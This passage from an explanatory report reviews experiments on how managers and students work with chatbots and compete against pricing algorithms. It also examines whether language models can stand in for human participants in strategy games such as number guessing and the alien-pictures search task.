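| Kinds of consideration, no time limit | 4.1 | 9.4 |
| Kinds of consideration, time limit | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Chose the right product, no time limit | 62% | 66% |
| Chose the right product, time limit | 54% | 65% |

The chatbot made people's lists much broader but did not significantly improve their predictions. Students would almost certainly have produced broader lists with the chatbot too, because anyone who copied its answers would score well on breadth. The researchers had instructed it to give strengths and weaknesses under the same headings they later used to measure breadth.

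It is still unclear whether the chatbot improves managers' predictions. Averaged over the two time conditions, it raised the share of correct choices by about 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The true effect could be slightly negative, or it could be as large as 17 points, which would matter a great deal to an investor. All participants also judged the same pair of products, so someone who simply liked water bottles would have looked like a good forecaster. A different pair might have given a different result.

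Participants with the chatbot felt more rushed, even when they had unlimited time, and felt less ownership of the lists. They also remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves. These reactions resemble those of the strong students in the Danish exam, which is modest evidence that students and managers have the same difficulties working with a chatbot.

### Competing with a pricing algorithm

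A firm can also encounter AI through a rival's pricing software. Normann and colleagues cite four earlier studies in which researchers decided who would use a pricing algorithm, and the algorithms raised prices in markets with human participants. When Normann and colleagues let their young, mostly student-like players choose whether to use an algorithm, prices ended up lower than without algorithms.

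The algorithm learned its strategy by playing against other algorithms. It charges 4, the most profitable price for the two firms together, as long as both firms charged 4 in the previous round. If the rival undercuts that price, the algorithm charges 1 in the next round. Once both firms have charged 1, it goes back to 4.

A person who always charges 4 against this algorithm earns 120 talers a round. A person who cuts to 3 earns 180, and can then match the algorithm's price of 1 and earn 30 before undercutting it again. This cycle earns the person an average of 105 a round, which is 15 less than always charging 4. It lowers the average earnings of the algorithm's owner by 105, because the owner earns nothing in one round and 30 in the next. Someone who wants to beat a rival may accept the smaller loss to cause the larger one, and an owner who loses that much has good reason to stop using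 the algorithm. The share of players who adopted it fell over the session.

These payoffs show how easily the result could reverse with other players. When the algorithm's rival keeps to 4, the market price is 4. When the rival runs the undercutting cycle, the price alternates between 3 and 1 and averages 2. Without algorithms, the average by the fifth game was 3.12. If every rival did one or the other, algorithms would lower prices only if more than 44% of rivals chose to undercut:

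4 − 2 × 0.44 = 3.12

Nobody knows which side of that line pricing managers would fall on. A manager whose bonus depends on profit may leave a cooperative algorithm alone, while one whose bonus depends on market share may undercut it. Managers might also charge more or less than students in the market without algorithms, which would move the line. The students' result is good evidence that people can stop an algorithm from keeping prices high, but much weaker evidence that real firms will do so.

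Players also adapt their strategy when they know that an opponent is a language model. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports a paid laboratory experiment in which each person played the number-guessing game against both people and models. They guessed lower against models, mainly because more of them chose 0, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Human Trust of AI Agents* (2026). The paper also reports that players who had found the best strategy in a two-player version were more likely to adapt.

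The average effect therefore depends on the share of strong reasoners in the pool. Suppose strong reasoners lower their guesses by 15 against a model and nobody else reacts. The average guess then falls by 6 in a pool with 40% strong reasoners and by 1.5 in a pool with 10%. Chief executives have guessed about as high as ordinary students in this game, so students from a highly selective university might react more to an AI rival than executives would.

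### Language models as simulated managers

To simulate an experiment, a researcher gives a language model the instructions that human players received, perhaps with a description of the person it should imitate, and records its choice. The researcher repeats this many times to build a sample, then compares the choices with human data. If the method worked, it would remove the main obstacles to studying managers, because a simulated executive costs a few cents and is always available. Researchers can check the method only where they have human results, and in strategy games those have come mostly from students.

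*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama, on 16 versions of the number-guessing game that researchers had already run with people. Each model made 50 guesses per version. *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) summarises the results. When the target was two thirds of the average guess, people had guessed 36.73 on average, while the models' averages ranged from 2.80 to 22.24. When the target was half the average, the average guess was about 27 for people, 12.72 for Claude and 2.00 for Llama.

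The models were much better at imitating changes in behaviour. People guess higher when the target depends on the highest guess instead of the average, and so did the models. Alekseenko and colleagues also told the models to act as someone who scores high or low on tests of cognitive reflection, or as someone angry. Like real people, the models guessed lower when acting as someone reflective and higher when acting as someone unreflective or angry.

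A researcher who simulates a manager also has to specify the opponents. Alekseenko and colleagues note from earlier research that opponents' sophistication strongly influences people's choices. In one experiment cited in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, people guessed lower against graduate students than against undergraduates. If a researcher describes the simulated player as a manager but does not describe the opponents, the model may respond as if it were playing against students, professors or other models. A low guess could then reflect an assumption about the opponents that no manager would make.

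More capable models may make worse surrogates. Alekseenko and colleagues compared versions of Llama of different sizes. The smallest guessed as high as people or higher, and the largest came close to the equilibrium of 0. A model of some size in between would presumably match students' average exactly, but this would not mean that it reasons like a student or would match students in another game. Most models released since are stronger, so without instructions to play like an ordinary person, their guesses are likely to be even further from people's.

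Albert and Billinger (2024), in *Reproducing and Extending Experiments in Behavioral Strategy with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o repeat an experiment on how people search for a good strategy. In the original, 69 people designed pictures for an alien with unknown tastes. Each picture had ten symbols that could be on or off, giving 1,024 combinations. The players sold one picture in each of 24 rounds and saw only what it earned. In the simplest version, each symbol added to the price independently, so a player could improve the picture one symbol at a time. In the hardest version, the value of each symbol depended on all the others, so a single change could ruin a good picture. Managers face a similar problem when a new price works only with a new product and a different sales force.

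Players had to decide when to stop experimenting and keep selling their best picture. Among both people and simulated GPT-4o players, more stopped as the game went on, and about 20% were still experimenting in the last round. But GPT-4o experimented more cautiously. Its new pictures differed from its best one so far by 1.31 symbols on average, compared with 2.36 for people. Its choices also varied much less from one simulated player to the next.

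The table applies the four standards to both experiments.

| What the models should get right | Number guessing | Alien pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | No: some models suggest that players come close to equilibrium | Yes: players search widely at first, then more narrowly |
| Same direction | Yes, for changes in the target and in the player's described character | Partly: searching declines over the rounds in both |
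| Same size | Depends on the model | No: difficulty changed how long models searched more than it did for people |
| Same level | No: guesses are far too low | Similar share still searching at the end, but much smaller changes |

Albert and Billinger tried to make their sample more varied by adding 14 players simulated with GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. The mixture closely resembled the human sample, but they chose it already knowing how varied the human choices were. A researcher simulating managers would not know this about managers' choices, and nothing suggests that adding one player from a weak model for every five from a strong one would give the right variety for executives. The abstract of the conference version (2025) makes a more modest case for simulated players, as a way to develop theories and hypotheses for later research.

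Variety among players matters in strategy games because a few unusual ones can change the result for everyone. In the weakest-link game, one employee who refuses to work hard holds back the whole team. If 5% of real employees refuse, about 19% of four-person teams will include at least one who does. A simulation that reproduced the average employee perfectly but left out those who refuse would predict that every team succeeds.

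### Testing simulated participants

Camuffo and colleagues publicly registered their methods for a more demanding test in *Synthetic Experiments for Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2025). They had designed an experiment in which 800 people devised ways to sell merchandise, some after training in causal reasoning and some with access to ChatGPT. They planned to repeat it with 16 samples of 800 simulated people, each created by a different method, to see which method came closest to the human results. When they last updated the registration, in May 2026, the work was still in development and they had posted no results.

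The plan rightly compares treatment effects as well as levels and checks whether the simulated answers are as varied as human ones, but its rule for success is too lenient. Camuffo and colleagues will call a method a close approximation if a statistical test finds no significant difference between its results and the human ones. Suppose ChatGPT improves people's scores by 0.3 standard deviations but simulated people's scores by only 0.15. Even a test aimed at that one difference would miss it about two thirds of the time. With 16 methods being tested, several poor ones could pass. As when comparing students with managers, it would be safer to accept only methods whose confidence intervals rule out a large error.

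A method that passed would still have been tested only on students, because the simulated people are college undergraduates. Using it to study managers would mean relying on two surrogates, the model for students and students for managers, and their errors can add up. If a model's estimate of a treatment effect is within 3 percentage points of the students' effect, and the students' effect is within 5 points of the managers', the model could be wrong about managers by up to 8 points. If the true effect on managers were 6 points, the model could get the direction of the effect wrong.

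Telling the model to act as a manager might reduce the error, or it might replace the error with a stereotype. The training data contains a great deal about how executives supposedly behave, much of it written by executives, and far less about how they behave in laboratory games. The model could also repeat published findings from its training data. A simulated wool buyer who ignores falling prices would then show only that the data included Burns's experiment, not that the model can predict what wool buyers will do in a new one.

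*Beyond Black Boxes* offers a way to test simulated managers directly. A researcher could give the restaurant-waste task to simulated people with the same ages, degrees and years in management as the 976 participants, and let them use the same two AI systems. If the simulation is accurate, the purpose-built system should improve the plans of people described as having ten or more years of experience and do little for the rest. The researcher should also use the simulation to predict the results of a new trial, because the 2024 reversal may have been due to chance and a newer model's training data may include it.
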